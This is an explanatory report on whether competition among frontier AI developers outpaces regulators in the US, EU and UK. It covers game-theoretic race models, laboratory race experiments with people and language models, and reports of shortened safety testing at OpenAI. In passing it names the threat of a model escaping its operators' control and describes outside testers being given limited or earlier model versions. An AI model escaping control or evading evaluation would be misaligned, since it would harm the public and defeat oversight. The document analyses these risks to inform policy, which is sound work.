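# Commercial competition and the oversight of AI: whether regulators can keep up, and how they and firms could jointly protect users

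## What the question asks, and who the firms and regulators are

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete to sell the most capable models, while public bodies try to keep those models from doing harm. The market took its present shape after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Legislators, researchers and the heads of AI companies now argue over whether competition pushes AI onto the market faster than any outside check can follow, and what firms and governments could do about it together. In this debate, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Deployment means making a model available to users, rather than developing it or using it inside the company. Oversight means any outside check on a developer that can find a problem and get it corrected.

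### The developers and how they earn money

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google (whose DeepMind unit makes Gemini), Meta, and xAI (which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX). Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek compete with them largely through open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run or alter because the trained parameters are public.

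Businesses pay for most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the analyst firm Sacra that draws on the company's stock-market filings. Of that sum, 79% came from metered use, which Anthropic prices by the amount of text its models read and write, and 21% came from subscriptions. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over a year supplied 74% of annual revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Sacra's *OpenAI* estimates that enterprise customers bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue. ChatGPT also has more than 100 million paying users, and advertising makes up about 6% of the company's income, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI told investors to expect $100 billion a year from advertising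 by 2030, according to a source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Google and Meta already get most of their revenue from advertising, and Google can build Gemini into products that people already use, such as its search engine and the Android phone system.

Customers switch easily between AI developers. Sacra notes that many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as each new release changes which model does a task best. A weak release can therefore cost a developer money within weeks. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about 20% below the company's own expectations, partly because its newest model was poorly received. The model can explain only part of the shortfall, since revenue had been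 flat for two months and GPT-6.2 came out only on 17 November. Early testers complained about working with the model, not about its being late, so developers can lose business over a bad release as well as a slow one.

Safeguards can also cost money. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it loses revenue when it closes accounts for misuse. The company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says this legal form requires it to "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The duty does not specify how much revenue the company should give up for safety.

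### The overseers

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. A June 2026 executive order set up early government access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but it gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

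In late September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline under it does not break the law. Under the first deadlines, set on 3 December, the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

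Washington has nonetheless stopped people from using particular models. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS. It intervened again that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a pending Senate bill to license advanced models would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. American oversight is therefore officially voluntary but sometimes compulsory in practice, and developers have few published rules for predicting when it will be compulsory. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own disclosure laws for frontier developers. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency,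 can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any trade, including AI.

The European Union has given its regulator much more explicit powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act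 obligations*. National authorities handle other AI systems within their borders.

The United Kingdom has strong AI testers but no dedicated AI regulator. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, evaluates frontier models with the developers' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, states that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear of an incident, or prevail when its safety assessment differs from the company's. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the government's position that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, through data protection, competition and equality law.

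That position has begun to shift. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). In October ministers instead proposed a clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The foreign reach matters because American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models that British people use, as the Commons committee points out.

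### Development, deployment and rule-making

Complaints that AI moves "too fast" can refer to three speeds. Development speed is how quickly a company's models become more capable, whether or not anyone outside the company has access to them. Deployment speed is how quickly the company releases those models to users. Rule-making speed is how quickly legislators and agencies write rules, bring them into force and gain the power to enforce them.

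AI development, deployment and rule-making can move at different speeds. Anthropic had developed a model, Mythos, that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, but limited its release in April 2026. Other firms deployed models quickly that year. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in mid-November, Google's Neon model followed within days, and Amazon released Ergo at the start of December. By comparison, most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, would take effect only after 18 months, by Hashim and colleagues' reading. If OpenAI continued to make a major release every two months, as it did that autumn, it would make about nine in that time.

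Regulatory lag is the time between a product's arrival and the date when an authority can enforce rules suited to it. Governments can still act during that time. The export directive came about two months after the limited release of Mythos, and the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Such measures are fast because they stop access to a model without settling what its developer must do to make it safe.

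Policies also differ in whether they slow the development or the deployment of AI. A review before release slows deployment but not development. Pacing deliberately keeps development slower than it could be so that safety work can catch up. The SAFE AI Act is the first American bill to attempt pacing. It would let CAISI set binding limits on how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow.

### Rules before release, duties to disclose, and liability

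Rules that apply before release can prevent a harm if someone knows what to test for. Licensing is the strictest kind. Under the MONITOR Act, the Senate bill mentioned above, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Rules of this kind also delay products, including those that would have hurt nobody.

Disclosure rules let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to inform others. State laws in America mostly take this form, requiring developers to publish a document describing their models' gravest risks and the precautions against them. In the EU, companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Disclosure rules are inexpensive and quick to introduce, but they protect a user only if somebody reads the information and can act on it.

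Liability comes after harm, when an injured person sues the developer for damages. A House Democrat circulated a draft in October 2026 to make such suits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability can work even if no regulator foresaw the danger, which is an advantage with a product that changes every few months. But the injured person has to prove what caused the injury, and the developer has to be able to pay. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance, according to Sacra.

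Some powers fall between these categories. For example, the AI Office can seek a model's recall after release but before a court has found anyone liable. Recall works for a model on the developer's own servers but works badly for an open-weight model, because copies stay on other people's machines.

### What users have at stake

A user may be a person typing into a chatbot or a company that has built a model into its own product. Both want a safe product that does not lead to injury or damage their systems, gives truthful answers and works the same way tomorrow as today. They want privacy for what they type, which may include medical questions, legal documents or a firm's unpublished code. They also want fair terms, including clear prices, notice of changes and some remedy when things go wrong, but a subscriber paying $20 a month has little power to bargain alone for these. Finally, they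 want advice that serves their own purposes, without manipulation on behalf of an advertiser or the developer.

Competition can serve these interests. After OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic bought Super Bowl ads promising to keep Claude ad-free. Some American companies that host Moonshot's Kimi K3 offer not to retain customer data.

Unlike harms to users, a catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model, for example if it helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its operators' control. Those people could not discipline the developer by taking their business elsewhere. American frontier bills concentrate on such events, with thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS. The harm from a chatbot giving one family a dangerous medical answer, or leaking one firm's files, would fall far below those thresholds. The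 EU's rules for frontier models cover a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Some harms fit neither group. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026, after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared there in connection with its Grok tool. The person shown in such an image is harmed as an individual but may never have used Grok. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms.

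### Four claims

The question of whether regulators can keep up, and whether firms can help them to protect users, contains four claims that evidence can support or undermine separately:

1. Rivalry makes firms move faster, or test less, than they would choose if the same limit bound them all.
2. Oversight adapts more slowly than products change.
3. The resulting gap harms users.
4. Joint arrangements between firms and regulators can narrow the gap at an acceptable cost.

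Racing usually means developing or deploying AI at the excessive speed that the first claim describes. In economic models, it can arise even among firms that would all prefer to go slower. A quick release does not prove that a firm is racing, because a firm without rivals may also hurry so that it can start earning income sooner. A firm's statement that it would slow down if the others did would be better evidence. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus in roughly this way. On this reading, the company would accept outside evaluators on its premises, but it thinks the rest of a slowdown must be done by the whole industry or not at all. That position is consistent with racing, but also with a company that would rather not slow down and is using the rest of the industry as an excuse.

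Slow rule-making matters only where existing rules don't fit. Data protection law, for example, covers a new chatbot from its first day. A gap in the rules does not automatically hurt anyone, because a careful developer may do more than the rules require and customers gain from competition in other ways. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, money that stayed with its customers. Joint arrangements have drawbacks, including delay, higher prices and regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all asked for outside testing of frontier models, and critics quickly replied that the largest companies can handle certification far more easily than a start-up can.

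The claims that rivalry cuts testing short and that oversight is too slow need separate evidence, because the first can be true when the second is false. In an invented example, a firm called Alder is about to sell a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chatbot gives wrong doses for small children, and Alder's usual twelve weeks of testing would reveal the fault in week ten. A rival, Birch, announces a similar product, so Alder stops testing after six weeks and releases the faulty chatbot. The regulator still keeps pace. Within a month of hearing about the wrong doses, it has written and enforced a rule that both firms must test children's doses before selling anything further.

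In a second country, there is no Birch, and the regulator takes two years to change its rules. Alder runs all twelve weeks of tests, corrects the doses and releases a sound product, then brings out a substantially new version every six months. By the time a rule for the original chatbot takes effect, Alder is selling its fifth version. Oversight has fallen far behind without any competition, though so far no child has received a wrong dose. A faster regulator would help here, whereas parents in the first country needed a limit on both firms, in force before Alder cut its tests short.

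## Why competing firms may move faster than any of them wants

The argument that rivalry pushes AI firms to move too fast has four premises. A firm that arrives first earns more than one that arrives later. Moving faster makes a serious accident more likely. An accident would hurt every firm in the market, whichever firm caused it. And no firm can make its rivals slow down. If all four hold, each firm has reason to hurry even if all of them would do better by slowing down together.

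The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented chatbot makers, compete for a market worth $100 million. If they test for equally long, they split it. If only one cuts its testing short, it arrives first and takes $80 million, leaving $20 million for the other. Each shortened test also adds 15 percentage points to the chance of an accident that destroys the whole market. Their expected earnings, in millions of dollars, are then:

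| | Birch tests fully | Birch cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests fully** | Alder 50, Birch 50 | Alder 17, Birch 68 |
| **Alder cuts testing** | Alder 68, Birch 17 | Alder 35, Birch 35 |

Alder expects to earn more by cutting its tests, whether Birch tests fully ($68 million against $50 million) or cuts its own tests ($35 million against $17 million). Birch faces the same choice, so both cut, and each expects $35 million instead of the $50 million it would expect if both tested fully. A promise to test fully would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

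The dilemma depends on the size of the numbers. If the early firm took only $55 million of the market, a firm that cut its tests while its rival kept testing would make about $47 million, less than the $50 million it would make if both tested. A firm whose rival had cut its tests would also do better by testing fully ($38 million against $35 million), so neither would cut. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher disputes the usual label and gives readers sliders to set their own estimate of the chance of doom.

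Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest firm wins, and if it has taken too few precautions, a disaster may follow that leaves everyone with nothing. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a firm minds losing. If winning is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the enmity. At zero enmity, a firm cares only that somebody wins safely, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so a firm will accept considerable danger to avoid losing.

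### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of these forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the firm chooses the share for capability research.

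*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that a race gives safety researchers less time to work with the models at each level of capability before the next level arrives. Going slower gives them more time, but it also means people spend longer living with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's calibration, the benefit of slowing down outweighs the added danger, because a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only add danger, and firms would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

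Gan calls the hazard that one more month of delay removes the "value of a month", V. A V of 1% means that the month lowers the total hazard, added up over the takeoff, by 0.01. A firm deciding for itself accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

while a common rule that delays every firm equally is worthwhile if

V ≥ r.

Here N is the number of firms, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less the same earnings are worth if they arrive a month later. A share π of the industry's final value goes to the winner of a single commercial prize, and the rest goes to every firm that survives the takeoff. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a firm's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ.

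The first inequality comes from adding up one firm's gains and losses from waiting a month alone. The industry's hazard falls by only V/N, because the other firms' models remain as dangerous as before. The firm loses r in postponed earnings and κ(N−1)π/N from a lower chance of winning the prize. Multiplying each term by N gives the condition above. Under a common rule all the firms wait, so the hazard falls by the full V. No firm loses ground to another, so each loses only r.

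Gan's main case has three firms, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5:

- racing firm: 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, or about 8.3%
- common rule: 0.25% a month

The industry would therefore gain twenty times what it lost from a delay worth 5% a month, but each firm acting alone would still refuse it. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.25%. Another 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, the risk that one firm's speed creates for others. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

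| Arrangement in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is a scenario input, not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Gan also assumes that racing firms spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ so that the model reproduces this. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be if firms were racing that hard in such dangerous conditions, but it cannot show that they are racing.

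With a starting probability of 25%, the racing firm's hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median probability is lower, at 5 to 10%. At 10%, a month of delay is worth 0.63% to firms at the assumed speed. That is less than the 0.75% that three firms would demand even with no prize to compete for, so impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to make them hurry. In the model, commercial competition is therefore less necessary to explain haste when the technology is less dangerous.

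The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If each firm is first made to count the full hazard of its own research, the probability falls from 75% to 33% with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65% (44% in the milder scenario). The order matters because the effects of the contest and of ignoring part of the hazard multiply each other. A firm that bears a third of the hazard it creates will take three times the risk for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize.

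The common rule in this model nearly halts research. At 0.06% of computing power, research reaches the end only because the firms' total computing power doubles every six months. Gan leaves out what customers would gain from having better AI sooner and what a catastrophe would cost people outside the industry. Including customers' gains would shorten the best delay, while including outsiders' losses would lengthen it, so 69 months is best only for the firms' owners.

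### One firm's restraint, audits and openness

A careful firm can do little alone. If one of Gan's three firms slows to the pace a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. Rivals might even speed up, because in Gan's model they slow in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is large enough compared with what every survivor keeps. The main case is exactly at that threshold. An unenforced joint promise would also fail, because each firm would gain by speeding up again from the agreed pace.

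Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, whose voluntary audits and controls set no limit on speed. The accord doesn't change the firms' incentive to race, so they go just as fast. Audits might lead them to devote more computing power to safety. If every firm raised that share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. But safer research makes speed less risky, and the racing firms would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the probability would be 4.1%.

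The size of that response is hard to believe. With 25% of computing power going to safety and 75% to capability research, none is left to serve customers. Gan's firms can do this only because the model leaves sales revenue out of their decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on that revenue, so real firms would have less room to speed up, and audits might achieve more than the model predicts. Even so, an audit that does not make speed more expensive gives a firm no new reason to slow down.

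Openness slows the firms in Gan's model. If every firm published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each firm's research would move all of them towards danger together. They would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Open-weight releases disclose much less than this. A company can release a finished model but keep its methods private, or publish late and have a head start until then. Gan's calculation also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

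### How the number of firms changes the race

Adding competitors raises each firm's hurdle from 5.0% a month with two firms to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two racing firms would complete the takeoff in about 28 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four or five would complete it in under 15 months, with an 81% probability. These figures assume that the number of firms doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each extra firm adds its own hazard, individual firms may slow down as more enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

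Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom if AGI arrives. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

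The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them; in smaller markets, a firm can expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda gave the reason for racing in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out as hard as one that had stayed in, so a firm that drops out gives up the chance of winning and gains little protection. Firms therefore move faster than any of them wants. This can also explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they might ask for common rules out of self-interest.

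Limits on resources have mixed effects here. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of doom in small markets and raises it in large ones. A cap on computing power could thus make a market of two or three firms more dangerous, because they would put what they had into speed and leave too little for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan that a single firm can influence the others by example. If it can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow too, and all of them may be better off. A public promise alone is not enough to make that commitment believable.

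### When firms might slow down without a government

Each firm in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so it cannot respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Under some conditions, these firms hold back voluntarily.

In their model a safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn and institutions prepare. While the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Pacing means advancing together exactly at the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both firms profit when they advance together. The threshold rises at speed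 g, a fraction of the firms' top speed of 1. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and what the firms do depends on where it falls:

- **Low risk**, below (1−g)(α−β): each firm earns more from a race than from pacing, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- **Middle risk**, between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α: both racing and pacing can last. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.
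- **High risk**, above (1−g)α: pacing can last, and a permanent race cannot. The leading firm gains from a brief pause even if its rival never slows.

When α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh set the discount rate at 3, in arbitrary time units, and the effective hazard at 0.9, which is in the middle region between the cutoffs. If two firms are level at the threshold and pace forever, each earns 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times its current profit flow. If they race forever, each earns only 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 times that flow, so both prefer pacing.

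Suppose one firm has a small lead. If it slows down and its rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, so it would not slow down first. If the leader could rely on its rival to start pacing once the rival drew level, the same formulas give the leader about 0.37, and slowing down becomes the better choice. The two cases differ only in what the leader expects its rival to do, so this is a problem of trust. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that believes its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat.

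Secrecy makes that belief harder to sustain. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival sees progress only after a delay. In the middle region, pacing can last through a short delay but may break down under a long one, because a firm that secretly speeds up keeps the lead it has built by the time anyone notices. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, a firm that cheated would earn 0.345 if its rival noticed at once and about 0.417 if its rival never noticed, compared with 0.40 from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Pacing can last through any delay in the high-risk region, but it can't be sustained in the low-risk region however short the delay is.

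The low-risk region weakens the usual argument for agreements between firms. Both firms there would reject a pact to pace at the threshold, because they earn more by racing. Their speed may still be far too high for everyone else, because the firms risk only their profits. Protecting the public would then require an outside rule, since leaving the firms to restrain each other would achieve nothing.

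Fudenberg and Koh's findings for the high-risk region seem to conflict with Gan's model, in which firms race towards a 75% chance of catastrophe, mostly because the two make different assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh assume two firms that can respond to each other and a threshold, visible to both, below which the risk is zero. The actual industry has more than two serious competitors and no agreed way to tell when a model's abilities have outpaced its safety. Gan rules out the conditional restraint ("I will slow down for as long as you do") on which Fudenberg and Koh's result depends. Companies would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case if they could observe one another's research, and closer to Gan's if they could not.

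### Races in the laboratory

Experiments can check whether people behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play the heads of two competing technology companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself. Against an opponent who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 units, while Safe earned 1. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front received 100 units, worth £2, or the players split them if they were level.

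Playing Unsafe put the winner, or both players if they tied, at risk of losing everything. For a winner who had always played Unsafe, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and for one who had played it half the time, it was half that. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions.

Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the rate was 64%. The players' general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. The rules may partly explain these results. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds breaks the tie and wins the 100 units. Even in the 90% group, that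 choice carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, so it is a very good bet at all three risk levels.

The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers had not planned. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as when the opponent had chosen Safe. The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose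 Unsafe again.

These findings are associations, since each choice in a repeated game depends on everything before it. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, so the experiment left out the shared risk that is central to the race argument. It still offers some evidence that people match a competitor's recklessness.

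Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models, recording 60 sequences of play for each. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time. People also varied more among themselves. When they sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns, the researchers found human players in every pattern, but found most models in only a few each.

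The models' choices are poor evidence about companies, and possibly about the models themselves. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not run that full check on the seven models they compared. In races with three to five players, they found no consistent effect of adding competitors. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading (33% against 20%), but this reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk. Forecasts of corporate behaviour that use language models to play the firms would probably depend on the model and the prompt.

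### Testing the premises against the AI market

The first premise requires a prize that lasts. Investors clearly expect a large one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists earlier valuations of about 30 times annual revenue for Anthropic, 75 times for OpenAI and 800 times for xAI. Such multiples show that investors expect the market to grow enormously, but they would make sense even if the leading firms kept changing. Business customers switch developers easily, which suggests that a lead in today's market brings little more than months of extra sales. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive cuts the share of computing power that racing firms devote to research from 50% to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

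A lead could last longer once AI does most of the research on its own successors. Gan's racing firms take 15 months to get halfway to superhuman science and three months to cover the rest, so a firm three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. Nobody knows whether the leader could turn that advantage into a lasting hold on customers. If executives believe it could, that may be enough to sustain the race, because a firm that overestimates the prize would take the same shortcuts on safety as one that judged it correctly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contends that fear of coming second leads competitors to undervalue waiting and to treat safety work as something that slows them down.

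The harm premise fits catastrophes far better than everyday injuries. A catastrophe would destroy every firm's business, yet Gan's firms still race because each controls only a third of the danger. Most harm to users does not hurt every firm. If Alder's chatbot recommends the wrong dose of medicine for a child, the family suffers most, Alder may pay damages, and Birch may gain customers. Competition can therefore hurt the careless firm, provided that customers find out.

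In a model from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms that ignore precautions move faster, but with some probability the public discovers it and stops buying their products. In the human experiment, a player facing a Safe rival earns 2.4 units per round by choosing Unsafe and 1 by choosing Safe. With those payoffs, the chance of discovery in each round would have to exceed 58% before Safe earned more on average, even without the 100-unit prize for finishing first.

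Whether safer products sell better therefore depends on what buyers can see. Early testers of GPT-6.2 knew that they disliked it, but customers cannot tell from a chatbot's answers that its developer skipped the last six weeks of testing, and they may never find out if nothing goes wrong. Firms have a commercial reason to test thoroughly for faults that appear quickly and that buyers can trace to the product, such as a coding assistant deleting a company's files. That reason is much weaker for rare or hidden dangers, unless someone outside the firm can examine the tests and publish the findings.

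## Does competition in fact shorten safety testing?

In the race models, firms under competitive pressure cut back on precautions. Evidence that real developers do the same has to come from their record. It could be a shortened test period, a weakened safety promise, or a staff warning that managers overruled. There must also be evidence linking the change to a rival, such as an internal message about a competitor's launch or a policy that makes precautions depend on what other firms do.

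Without evidence tying shorter testing to competition, other explanations remain possible. Software may now do in a day the checks that used to take people a month. Small updates may need less checking than a new model, and six updates tested for a month each get as much testing in total as one release tested for six months. Testing also uses computing power, which a developer may be short of even without competitors.

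### The time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They compared the testing of GPT-4, from 2023, with that of o3, which OpenAI was about to release. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, then published its own figure for o3 and the related model o4-mini. In July 2026 testers described similar pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

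| Models | Who did the testing | Time allowed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Testers in general | Six months | Unnamed sources, to the Financial Times |
| o3 | Some testers | Less than a week | Unnamed sources, to the Financial Times |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Three weeks | METR, in its published evaluation |
| Frontier models of 2026, not named | Some outside testers | Days instead of weeks | Testers, to Axios |

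OpenAI evidently gave some o3 testers more time than others, so comparing six months with the shortest o3 testing period may overstate the drop. But METR had three weeks, which is still less than an eighth of six months. Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* recounts that METR also tested an earlier version of the model than the one OpenAI released, and warned that more thorough testing would probably reveal further capabilities. OpenAI called the two versions "basically identical".

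The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that, according to the Financial Times' sources, OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who was testing o3 at the time gave a slightly different reason, that "there is more demand for it", and called the haste reckless. High demand would tempt a monopolist to hurry too, but the temptation is stronger when customers can buy from someone else.

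OpenAI attributed its shorter tests to efficiency. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness using automated tests. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same week, OpenAI added that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated evaluations to keep up with this "faster cadence". Better tools and smaller updates could both justify shorter tests.

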